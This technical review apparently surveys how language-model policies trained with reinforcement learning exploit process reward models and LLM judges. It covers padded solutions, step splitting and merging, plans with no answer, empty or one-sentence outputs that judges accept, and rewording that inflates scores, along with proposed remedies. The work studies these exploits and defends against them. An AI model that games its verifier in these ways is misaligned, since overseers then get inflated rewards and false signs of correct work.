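Summed returns encourage other exploits besides padding. Cheng and colleagues show the scores for one nine-step solution from training. Their verifier gives wrong steps negative scores. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The figures use T = 1 and no baseline, so a positive return makes a step more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

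| Step | Purpose | Score | Summed return | PURE's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solving, first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
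| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed returns, training makes all three planning steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, even step 4, which scored 0.90, so the policy learns to plan and then stop. PURE makes every step less likely, as an outcome reward would for a failed solution, and has its largest effect at the first error.

In one output with this exploit, the policy is asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12. It writes seven headed steps that recommend identities and substitutions. The last step proposes adding the results, but the policy never calculates the final value. The headings in the 2024 example, such as "Establish formula", also read like parts of a plan. A plan contains few claims that can be wrong, so a verifier that looks for errors finds none. Negative scores do not solve this problem, because they make attempting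 a solution riskier than writing a plan.

### When training collapsed

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using the verifier they had trained on PRM800K. With summed returns, training collapsed at about the 25th policy update. Outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems did not prevent this. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, compared with 39.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training.

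With PURE's formula, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% when trained using only the verifier's scores, about the same as the 48.3% from outcome rewards alone. Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks.

The stability did not last when the verifier was the only reward. At update 270, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while the share of correct answers, which the researchers recorded but did not use for training, fell sharply. The policy had begun to exploit the verifier itself by producing nearly empty outputs. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the verifier alone. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, so a user would have to stop training in time and could not tell from the verifier's scores when to do so. Replacing the sum made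 reward hacking start about ten times later but did not prevent it.

Repetition can also return under PURE's formula. In a run that combined outcome rewards with step scores at double weight, Qwen2.5-7B trained normally for 360 updates. Then some solutions with correct answers became long and highly repetitive, and training collapsed within five updates. The verifier did not penalize these solutions, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the lack of such patterns in its training data. When they withheld the outcome reward from any solution in which a program detected repeated text, the policy repeated itself in different words, which the program could not detect.

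### Padding outside mathematical solutions

Padding also appears in tasks without step scores, whenever repeated text can increase the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better one. The models earned an outcome reward for choosing correctly and an additional process reward for writing a critique that resembled a human one.

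The researchers first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also makes. Extra points can raise recall but never lower it, so the model produced too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for how many of the model's points match the critic's. This worked for a while, but late in long training runs the model began to repeat identical critiques. Responses became very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

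This reward had a fixed maximum, so a maximum alone does not prevent padding if repetition helps the policy reach it. With F1, for example, a judge that counts every copy of a matching point as another match would overestimate the share of good points. In response, Wang and colleagues instructed the language model that measures resemblance to check for repeated arguments first.

*Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) also rewarded length directly. It trained models with about 3 billion parameters to answer questions about charts, and one of its several rewards was for responses of 150 to 400 tokens, to encourage fuller reasoning. In some runs, the model reached the minimum by adding blank lines or repeating the same step. This usually happened early in training, and models that collapsed in this way never recovered. The researchers then gave half of the reward to responses that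 reached 100 tokens, so that length could grow gradually. They withheld the whole reward from responses with more than five line breaks in a row.

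## Step splitting and step merging

Besides padding a solution with extra text, a policy can raise its reward by moving the boundaries between steps while keeping the reasoning the same. Training programs usually identify steps by marks in the text, such as line breaks, headings or tags. *PDCR* (2026) lists splitting at line breaks or after sentence-ending punctuation as the most common method. The policy writes these marks, so training can change where it puts them. If a reward formula depends on the number of steps, the policy can gain by step splitting, which divides the same reasoning into more steps, or by step merging, which combines it into fewer.

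### Why an average favors splitting

Suppose a solution has five steps and the verifier marks one wrong. The share of correct steps is 4/5, or 0.80. If the policy splits the four correct steps into 19 smaller ones, the share rises to 19/20, or 0.95, although the reasoning and the mistake are the same.

The table shows how the results of three formulas change when the policy splits the same text into 1, 5 or 20 steps. The verifier gives a score of 1 to each correct step and 0 to each wrong step, and it makes no mistakes.

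| Formula | One error: 1 step | One error: 5 steps | One error: 20 steps | No error: 1 step | No error: 5 steps | No error: 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Share of correct steps | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Summing step scores rewards splitting in every solution. The share of correct steps rewards it only in flawed solutions, because a solution without errors already has a share of 1. Splitting doesn't change the minimum in either case if the verifier is accurate. But if the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, whatever their length, a solution without errors passes every check 90% of the time with 5 steps and 67% of the time with 20, so a minimum or a product favors merging.

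### From 19 steps to 39

Rahman and colleagues observed both exploits when they trained a policy against their generative verifier, which they had trained on a judge's majority votes. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they had first taught to put each step between tags. It wrote 16 solutions per problem. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), computes a solution's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

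One of the four reward formulas they tested was

reward = 0.4 × (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 if the verifier accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. With a verdict of 0, splitting raises the reward of the five-step example from 0.32 to 0.38. GRPO can magnify this 0.06 increase, which is a tenth of what a verdict of 1 adds, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four solutions in a group fail, and three earn 0.32 while the split one earns 0.38. The split solution has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. Under an outcome reward, a solution would get the same +1.73 for being the only correct one of four. On problems that the policy always fails, splitting can therefore determine which solution training reinforces.

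During training, the reward and the average number of steps rose together. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to the same competition problem, which asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Both reach the right answer, 70, but the solution from training step 80 has 19 steps and the one from training step 270 has 39. The earlier solution rewrites the two numbers in terms of the base in its first three steps. The later one takes ten steps to do this, with separate steps for explaining the notation, introducing each number and simplifying 1 × b + 7 to b + 7. Some of the new steps only restate the problem, so the increase comes from padding as well as splitting.

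The longer solution also wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, then rules it out two steps later. If the verifier marks only the listing step wrong, the share of correct steps is 38/39, or 0.97. With one wrong step among 19, the share would be 0.95.

### Splitting to isolate an error

A formula can encourage splitting even if it doesn't count steps. Rahman and colleagues' Selective Advantage gives every step the advantage of the whole solution, but sets it to zero where the verifier's mark on the step disagrees with the solution's outcome. Steps marked correct in a failed solution are therefore not penalized, and steps marked wrong in a successful one are not rewarded.

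The number of steps grew even more in this experiment. The verifier performed poorly on the long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong, so successful solutions kept nearly all of their positive advantage. The formula also implies that failed solutions lost most of their penalty. When the verifier marks one of five equally long steps wrong, training discourages 20% of the text, compared with less than 3% when it marks one of 39.

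*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) reports a related exploit of a method that rewards the steps before the first error. Suppose each step is 60 tokens long and the third contains an error in its last ten tokens. The reward covers the first two steps, or 120 tokens. If the policy splits the third step into six steps of ten tokens, only the last is wrong, and the reward covers 170 tokens. In training, the policy learned to split large faulty steps this way, which made its solutions fragmented and wordy.

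The remedy was to leave a small part at the end of the correct text unrewarded, so that most of the new small steps fall outside the rewarded part. On AIME 2025 problems, this led to substantially fewer steps per solution than rewarding all of the correct text, and it improved accuracy. This is one of the few direct tests of a remedy for step splitting.

### Dividing by the number of steps favors merging

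Rahman and colleagues also tested Global Step-Reward, a formula from earlier work on training a policy and a verifier together. In a solution with K steps, each correct step earns 1/K and each wrong step −1/K. The algorithm subtracts the average of all step rewards in the group from each reward, divides by their standard deviation, and adds up the results from the current step to the end. This sum makes up 20% of the advantage, and the other 80% comes from the verdict.

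Without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy learned to put its entire solution inside a single pair of step tags. Rahman and colleagues explain that each step's reward is divided by the number of steps, so a single correct step earns the full reward of 1, while each step in a longer solution earns less. The totals are equal, since five correct steps at 0.2 also add up to 1, but the baseline turns the smaller reward per step into a strong preference for one step.

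Suppose a group contains two entirely correct solutions, one with a single step and one with five. The six step rewards average 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

| | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Reward per step after normalization | +2.24 | −0.45 |
| Sum from the first step | +2.24 | −2.24 |

The verdicts are the same, so only the step rewards separate the solutions. Training makes the merged solution more likely and every step of the longer one less likely, although the verifier marked no step in either as wrong. If most steps in a group were wrong, the average step reward would be negative, and subtracting it once per step would favor longer solutions instead.

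Rahman and colleagues mention step penalties as the remedy. The collapse to one step and the unlimited growth under Selective Advantage both occurred in runs without such penalties, which suggests that the penalties prevented them. However, the researchers give no formula for the penalty and do not compare accuracy with and without it.

A penalty on the number of steps can itself reward merging them. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) uses such a penalty to make reasoning more concise and counts each paragraph between blank lines as a step. Deleting the blank lines would lower the count without removing any reasoning.

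### PURE's one-step solutions

Cheng and colleagues found the same kind of bias in an early version of PURE, their method that bases the return on the worst step. PURE does not divide rewards by the number of steps, but this version did so when computing its baseline, the average reward per step in the other solutions to the problem. The algorithm subtracted the baseline at every step, so when two solutions had the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more.

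Suppose the policy writes the same text twice, once in three steps and once in nine, and the lowest step score is 0.9 both times. At a very low temperature, PURE gives the worst step a reward of 0.9 and the others 0, so each solution's rewards total 0.9. With only these two solutions in the group, each provides the baseline for the other.

| | Three steps | Nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total step reward | 0.9 | 0.9 |
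| Average reward per step | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Baseline subtracted at each step | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Baseline subtracted in total | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Advantage at the first step | +0.6 | −1.8 |

The policy eventually wrote its whole solution as one very long step. The verifier then gave the solution a single score, so it no longer provided feedback on individual steps.

Cheng and colleagues removed the bias with a baseline computed over tokens. If G_l is the return at token l and N is the maximum length that training allows, the formulas are

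- baseline = (G₁ + … + G_N) / N, averaged over the other solutions
- advantage at token t = G_t − baseline

Positions after the end of a solution have a return of 0. The algorithm now subtracts the baseline once from each token's return, instead of once for every remaining step. In the example, suppose N is 1,000 and the worst step ends at token 200 in both versions. The return is 0.9 for the first 200 tokens and 0 after that, so the baseline is 0.9 × 200 / 1,000 = 0.18. Both versions therefore have an advantage of 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72 at the first token. Dividing by N instead of the solution's own length avoids a separate length bias.

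### Lost delimiters in ExpRL

A rule about length can also cause merging. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for partial progress on hard problems to prepare it for later training on final answers. A language model judge compared the policy's partial solutions with a human-written solution. The program split each solution at the heading mark `###` because the policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, already used it between steps, and about 98.3% of its solutions contained at least one before training.

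If s_t is the judge's score for the solution up to step t, and T is the number of steps, the advantages are

- first step: s₁ − s_T
- later steps: s_t − s_(t−1)

For example, scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −0.75, +0.25 and +0.5. A solution with only one step gets an advantage of s₁ − s₁ = 0.

After training, most solutions contained very few heading marks, and many had one or none. The formula gives such solutions little or no step-level signal. Xiang and colleagues attribute the change mainly to length clipping, which gave a reward of 0 to any solution longer than 16,384 tokens. Solutions grew longer during training, then shortened sharply once they started reaching the limit.

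In a run without length clipping, the number of marks still varied widely and did not collapse. That run also used a different model, a version of Qwen3-4B with thinking mode turned off, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping. The researchers leave open how step rewards, heading marks and clipping interact.

The training still helped despite the loss of delimiters. After the later stage with final-answer rewards, the model scored 63.4% on AIME 2026, compared with 58.8% for a model trained with final-answer rewards in both stages.

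### Taking the boundary away from the policy

A training program can set step boundaries itself and ignore the policy's marks. But *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the field has no principled way to tell where a thought begins and ends, and that a badly placed cut can make a verifier penalize valid reasoning. Step boundaries therefore need to be hard for the policy to manipulate and to produce segments the verifier can interpret.

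Fixed-length segments are the simplest option. Li and colleagues, in their work on penalizing unhelpful steps, group the text into steps of about M tokens and allow at most K steps. If a solution would exceed K steps, they increase M. Adding line breaks therefore creates no new steps, and adding text creates none once the solution has K steps.

A fixed cut can fall in the middle of an equation. This matters less for Li and colleagues because they measure how much each segment raises the probability of the right answer, rather than having a verifier judge its text. Their accuracy gains show that training with fixed segments can work, but not that fixed segments are better than other ways of cutting, because their experiments compared ways of distributing a length penalty.

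Another option is to cut where the policy is uncertain about the next token. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. H is near 0 when one token is almost certain, and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible. High entropy often marks a point where the reasoning could take a different direction.

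Most of the direct evidence for such cuts concerns verifier quality. *More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used high-entropy cuts to train a verifier that performed comparably to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on ProcessBench with 1.5% as much step-level training data. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cut where the policy had low confidence in the next word. Its verifier gave strong best-of-N results and cost over 30% less to build than existing open verifiers. Neither result shows what a policy would do if it could get more reward by moving the cuts.

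Several training methods also use uncertainty. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) marks tokens that the policy gave a probability below 0.9 and puts roughly the same number of them in each segment. In its example, the policy makes mistakes at many of these tokens, and ordinary step boundaries would divide them unevenly. *SHAPE* (2026) argues that entropy is a more reliable sign of a turning point than the probability of the chosen token.

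*PRPO* (2026) splits each solution at the k largest entropy spikes that are at least m tokens apart. If a solution is long enough to contain k such spikes, the number of segments is fixed, so the policy cannot gain by changing it. The policy could still change where the cuts fall, since training alters the probabilities that determine entropy. *PRPO* cites earlier experiments in which high-entropy tokens generally became more uncertain during training while the others stayed stable. This suggests that the spikes remain detectable in ordinary training, but the experiments did not test a policy that benefits from moving them. *TRACES* (2026) notes that entropy cuts often separate parts of an equation and require access to the model's internal probabilities.

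A separate model can also divide the text, as was done for the test solutions in ProcessBench. This can produce more meaningful steps, but it adds a model call for every solution, and the policy may learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. If the policy makes the first division instead, it could avoid some checks by splitting finely enough. In *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), an annotating model reads the existing steps and lists how they depend on one another, using about 18 tokens per step. A solution with 174 steps could exhaust the annotating model's output limit of 4,096 tokens. The program then failed to read the result, which happened about 29% of the time, and got no information about the solution's structure. The remedy was to set a target number of steps for each solution, but the training runs that compared targets lasted only four updates, too few to reveal a slow exploit.

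*StepWiser* (2025) instead trains the policy to divide its own reasoning into coherent chunks. This did not reduce performance, but it lets the policy control the boundaries.

### Scores that do not depend on the step count

The program can keep using the policy's own steps if the reward formula gives the same reward wherever the step boundaries fall. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) joins consecutive steps with the same verdict into one "thought", which receives a single reward. Three correct steps, one wrong step and two more correct steps become three thoughts, and cutting each correct step into ten still gives three. The method aims to prevent the policy from collecting reward by repeating a pattern that the verifier scores highly, and it reduces the effect of noisy step scores. It depends on accurate verdicts, because a single false alarm would divide a long correct thought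 into three.

Potential-based rewards make the total reward for a solution independent of how it is split into steps. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies the telescoping sum to a model that scores reasoning, so the step rewards add up to the final score minus the initial score. If the score before any reasoning is 0, the total is the score of the finished response, and training needs neither intermediate scores nor step boundaries. However, training on this total alone gives the policy no information about which part of the response was good.

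*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows that steps can also come from comparing solutions. When several solutions to a problem begin with the same tokens, the shared beginning acts as a step that ends where the solutions diverge. Its score is the average outcome reward of the solutions that share it. If three solutions share a beginning and only one is right, the beginning scores 1/3.

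Sullivan and Koller prove that ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to training on these scores if the algorithm makes one update per batch and weights all tokens equally. They also found that sampled solutions often share beginnings in real training. Extra line breaks cannot increase the total reward, because every score comes from final answers. However, the method needs final answers and gives no separate credit to parts of a solution that no other sample shares.

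When no reference answers are available, the verifier's verdict on the whole solution can also serve as a reward that doesn't depend on the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues compared this reward with their step-based formulas. Averaged over MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems, the verdict alone gave 41.1% accuracy, about the same as Global Step-Reward at 41.2%, while Selective Advantage reached 44.0%. The formula that included the share of correct steps did worst. Of the three formulas that used step information, only Selective Advantage benefited from it, and without a penalty that formula also made the number of steps grow without limit.

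## Plausible filler and fluent wrong steps

A reward formula that ignores the number of steps removes the incentive for padding and for moving step boundaries, but the policy can still exploit the scores. How it does this depends on what the verifier has learned to measure. A verifier that detects errors gives high scores to text that asserts nothing, because such text contains no errors. If the verifier instead predicts success, text that looks like successful work scores high even when the reasoning is wrong.

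The egg problem illustrates both weaknesses. "Let's first work out how many eggs are left" is plausible filler if the policy stops there, because it is harmless but solves nothing. "Taking the 18 used eggs from 60 leaves 48, which divides evenly into packs of six" is a fluent wrong step. The baker has 42 eggs left, but the step includes the calculation and reaches a number that divides evenly, as correct solutions to such problems usually do.

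### How often wrong steps pass

*PRMBench* (Song, 2025) tests how well verifiers detect errors in individual steps. On this benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, accepts 41.8% of wrong steps. The generative verifier GenPRM-7B accepts only 26.1% of wrong steps but also rejects nearly half of the correct ones.

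*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* attributes this leniency partly to the training labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout, because a failed solution often contains many good steps before its first error. A verifier trained to predict each label separately can therefore do well by favouring the label "correct". The Qwen verifier was trained on other data, so the PRM800K figures are only indirect evidence about it.

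Accepting wrong solutions does more lasting harm than rejecting right ones. Suppose a share p of the policy's solutions is right, and the verifier accepts all of these and a share α of the wrong ones. If best-of-N picks at random among the accepted solutions, its accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

With α = 0.2, this limit is 68% if the policy solves a problem 30% of the time but only 13% if it solves the problem 3% of the time, so the same verifier is much less reliable on problems that the policy rarely solves. More samples cannot raise the limit. A verifier that rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one has no such limit and only needs more samples.

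Training can amplify an overestimate further. In theory, the optimal policy multiplies each step's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score / β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original policy. At β = 0.1, scoring a wrong step 0.3 too high makes it about 20 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as an accurate score would.

### Editing solutions to see what changes the score

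Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested verifiers with different objectives. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they scored each solution by its lowest step score. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used the last step score.

The researchers had GPT-4o edit solutions and questions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits changed only the wording or the order within a step, so they should not change a verifier's score. The other four removed the question, replaced it with an unrelated one, changed its numbers, or added an invented assumption to the solution. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers inspected those that changed a score by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter version of each verifier.

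| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed the scores, so neither verifier simply scores longer text higher, as some whole-answer reward models do. Their scores for damaged solutions were much less consistent. Tiwari and colleagues report that Skywork missed many invented assumptions, which fits the small average change in its scores. Qwen lowered its scores for some of these solutions by a full point but left its scores for many others almost unchanged.

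For unrelated questions, they report the opposite pattern. Skywork's score most often fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's usually didn't change. This conflicts with the averages in the table, where Qwen's score fell by more than Skywork's. The experiment shows that verifiers can miss a mismatched question, but leaves some doubt about which of the two misses it more often.

A high score after an edit is not always a mistake. In one example, the edit inserts into a remainder calculation the assumption that a and b are both greater than 20. If the later steps never use this assumption, the solution can still reach the right answer, so a high score would be accurate as a prediction of success even though it would be wrong as a judgment of the step.

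The researchers also used gradients to search for added text that raises the scores of flawed solutions, and found that verifiers differ greatly in how well they resist this attack.

### Consistency matters more than the question

The small effect of removing the question agrees with an earlier study, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, in which Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) edited the inputs of several reward models, including Skywork's verifiers. Removing the question generally changed scores less than replacing it with another problem's question or changing the numbers in it. It also changed scores much less than removing every reasoning step and leaving only the final answer.

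They then ran best-of-N with the edited inputs given to the verifier and the candidate solutions unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter verifier in the first row and a step-level verifier built on Llama-3.1-8B in the second.

| Policy and N | No selection | Real question | No question | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
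| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, N = 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, N = 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Selection kept most of its benefit when the verifiers did not see the question, but the Llama verifier did worse than no selection when it saw a question from another problem. Verifiers therefore use the question when they have it, but can rank solutions fairly well without it. One likely reason is that a solution often repeats the important numbers from the question, so a verifier can check the arithmetic and the links between steps from the solution alone.

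Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score reasoning on its coherence rather than on whether it answers the question. In best-of-N this may do little harm, because every candidate is an attempt at the same question. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy can learn to write a coherent solution to a different question. Rahman and colleagues observed this in a policy that tried and failed to solve the given problem, then appended a different problem with its solution. Their verifier gave the whole response full reward.

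### Training against each verifier

Tiwari and colleagues next tested whether ordinary training would find such weaknesses. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only a verifier's score as the reward. One run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork verifier, and the other used the Qwen verifier from the editing experiment.

With Skywork, the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. Its average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy on the same problems peaked at 3–4%, or about one of the 30.

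With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence makes no mathematical claim, so the verifier has no error to find. An accurate predictor of success would score it very low, because this policy almost never solves these problems.

### How much of the reward came from style

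To find out what the Skywork verifier was rewarding, the researchers had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems, which it had not seen in training. They then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. If the higher reward came from the mathematics, rewording should not reduce it.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

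The share of the gain that disappears with rewording is

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the other 57% to content. The 57% means only that part of the higher reward remained after the wording was changed, which could also happen with elaborate calculations that lead nowhere. Accuracy stayed near zero during training, so the figure does not mean that the reasoning improved.

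The 43% is also approximate because the study reports no comparable test on the original policy's solutions. Rewording might lower their scores too, in which case training didn't cause all of the drop. If they lost 0.02, the average loss for Skywork's larger verifier in the editing experiment, the share due to learned style would be (0.169 − 0.02) / 0.395, or 38%, and a larger loss would reduce it further. The drop of 0.169 is still many times the loss from rewording ordinary solutions, which supports the claim that the policy had learned phrases and patterns that the verifier overrates.

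### A small policy on very hard problems

The low accuracy in these runs is weaker evidence than it first appears, because AIME problems are far too hard for most 1.5-billion-parameter models from 2024 and the policy had little accuracy to gain under any reward. The choice of problems also made exploits more likely. If a policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight solutions includes a correct one less than 8% of the time. In all other groups, the verifier only ranks wrong solutions against each other, so training reinforces whichever kind scores best.

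The runs therefore don't rule out that the same verifiers could improve a policy that can already solve many of its training problems. The collapse to a single sentence is stronger evidence of a fault in the verifier, because no policy should get a perfect score for giving that sentence as a complete solution.

### Empty outputs from stronger policies

More capable policies also ended up exploiting the verifier. In the PURE runs that Cheng and colleagues trained on the verifier's scores alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on MATH-500 before its outputs collapsed to "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The stronger policy and easier problems allowed real progress before the collapse.

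Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that a discriminative verifier usually scores each step without access to later steps. "Thank you." is not a mathematical error, and a full solution might still follow, so the verifier gives it a high score. This does little damage in a normal solution, because the later steps get their own scores. But if the response ends there, that high score becomes the score of the whole response.

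PURE's worst-step scoring makes stopping early more attractive. In the padding example, the five useful steps together score 0.85, the minimum among them, but the first step alone would score 0.98.

Cheng and colleagues considered this kind of reward hacking inevitable when current discriminative verifiers provide the only reward. They suggested generative verifiers as a possible remedy.

### Labels can change the exploit

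A later replication shows that the collapse is not inevitable, at least over a training run of ordinary length. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used PURE's code and the same three policies, with three random seeds for each combination and up to 532 updates. It compared two verifiers, both trained from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the solutions in PRM800K. The supervised verifier learned from the dataset's human labels, while the unsupervised one learned from the original model's estimates of where the first error was.

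The table shows what happened when each verifier's scores were the only reward.

| Policy | Supervised verifier | Unsupervised verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nearly empty outputs from about update 30 | A single opening step from about update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapse within 50 updates | No sign of reward hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapse after several hundred updates | No sign of reward hacking |

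The supervised verifier gave empty or extremely short responses a reward of about 0.65. In some runs, the policy later switched to continuing the prompt's instructions, for example by advising the reader to define any variables clearly, again without making any claim about the problem.

With the unsupervised verifier, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a relevant, correct opening step and then stopped. Asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it stated only that 2n − 7 must equal 3 or −3. The verifier gave this response 0.99, and similar openings to other problems scored between 0.94 and 0.99. These scores were right for single steps, but the reward was flawed because it didn't require the policy to finish the solution.

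To find out why the verifiers failed differently, the researchers trained a third one using the supervised verifier's training method and labels generated by the unsupervised verifier. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B against it, the policy put its entire solution into one long step instead of producing empty outputs. This suggests that the labels, rather than the training method, made the supervised verifier vulnerable to empty text. The test used only one policy, and the researchers have not identified which feature of the labels is responsible.

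The two mathematics models also improved without any outcome reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 82.9% on MATH-500 with the unsupervised verifier, versus 80.1% when trained on final answers. The unsupervised verifier also reads from left to right, so reading in that order does not by itself cause a collapse within 532 updates, though longer training might still produce one.

Error-detection skill does not explain the difference from the original PURE runs. In every run, policies exploited the verifier that Cheng and colleagues trained, although it was better at finding errors in ordinary solutions. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 57.5, compared with about 48 for the unsupervised verifier. The comparison shows that a verifier with a good benchmark score can still be exploited. It does not show that weaker error detection is safer, because the two verifiers also differ in size and starting model.

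### Judges that read the whole response

A judge may accept a response that contains no solution, even when it reads the complete response. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, the response and the correct answer, and had to decide whether the response matched that answer. During training, the policy collapsed to responses of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently marked as correct.

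The researchers then gave such phrases to other judges as complete responses. The table shows how often each judge accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 23.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.1% |
| o1 | 2.2% |

Larger judges were often more vulnerable, as with the two Qwen models. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially, but having the judge reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help. These models judged final answers rather than steps, and all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not carry over directly to step-level verifiers or to current models. But they show that a judge can accept an empty response even when it sees the full response and the correct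 answer.

Actions can also be filler. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with software tools, using a judge's score for each turn and a separate outcome reward for the finished result. The turn scores encouraged useful habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on earlier decisions. But after update 30, the turn scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model kept calling tools and gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final edit.

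## Verifiers built to be harder to exploit

A reward formula can limit what the policy gains from an exploit, but which text scores highly depends on the verifier. Researchers have therefore changed the verifier itself, for example by having it write out its checks or by retraining it on the policy's newest outputs. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how easily a verifier can be exploited. Experiments in which a search or a policy optimizes against it give better evidence.

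### Generative verifiers trained on votes

Generative verifiers usually read the whole solution, which should prevent the exploit in which nearly empty outputs score well because the verifier cannot see what follows a step. In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude that generative verifiers also typically select better solutions than discriminative verifiers built on the same model.

Rahman and colleagues tested generative verifiers in training, using labels made without known answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B labelled every step by majority vote over 16 checks, as described earlier. The researchers then randomly picked one of the checks that agreed with the vote on every step and used it as a training example. Voting removes a judge's occasional mistakes but not those it makes in most of its checks.

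The researchers used about 63,000 such examples to train one verifier that explains each step before marking it and another that outputs only the marks. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 for each solution that the verifier accepted as a whole. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Verifier's F1 on ProcessBench | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
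| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 34.5% |
| Known answers | – | 43.9% |
| Verifier that only marks steps | 67.5 | 44.1% |
| Verifier that explains each step | 65.7 | 47.4% |

The verifier with the lower benchmark score worked better as a reward. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, accuracy was 41.1% with the verifier that gives explanations, 34.0% with the one that only marks steps, and 33.5% with one that gives only a verdict on the whole solution.

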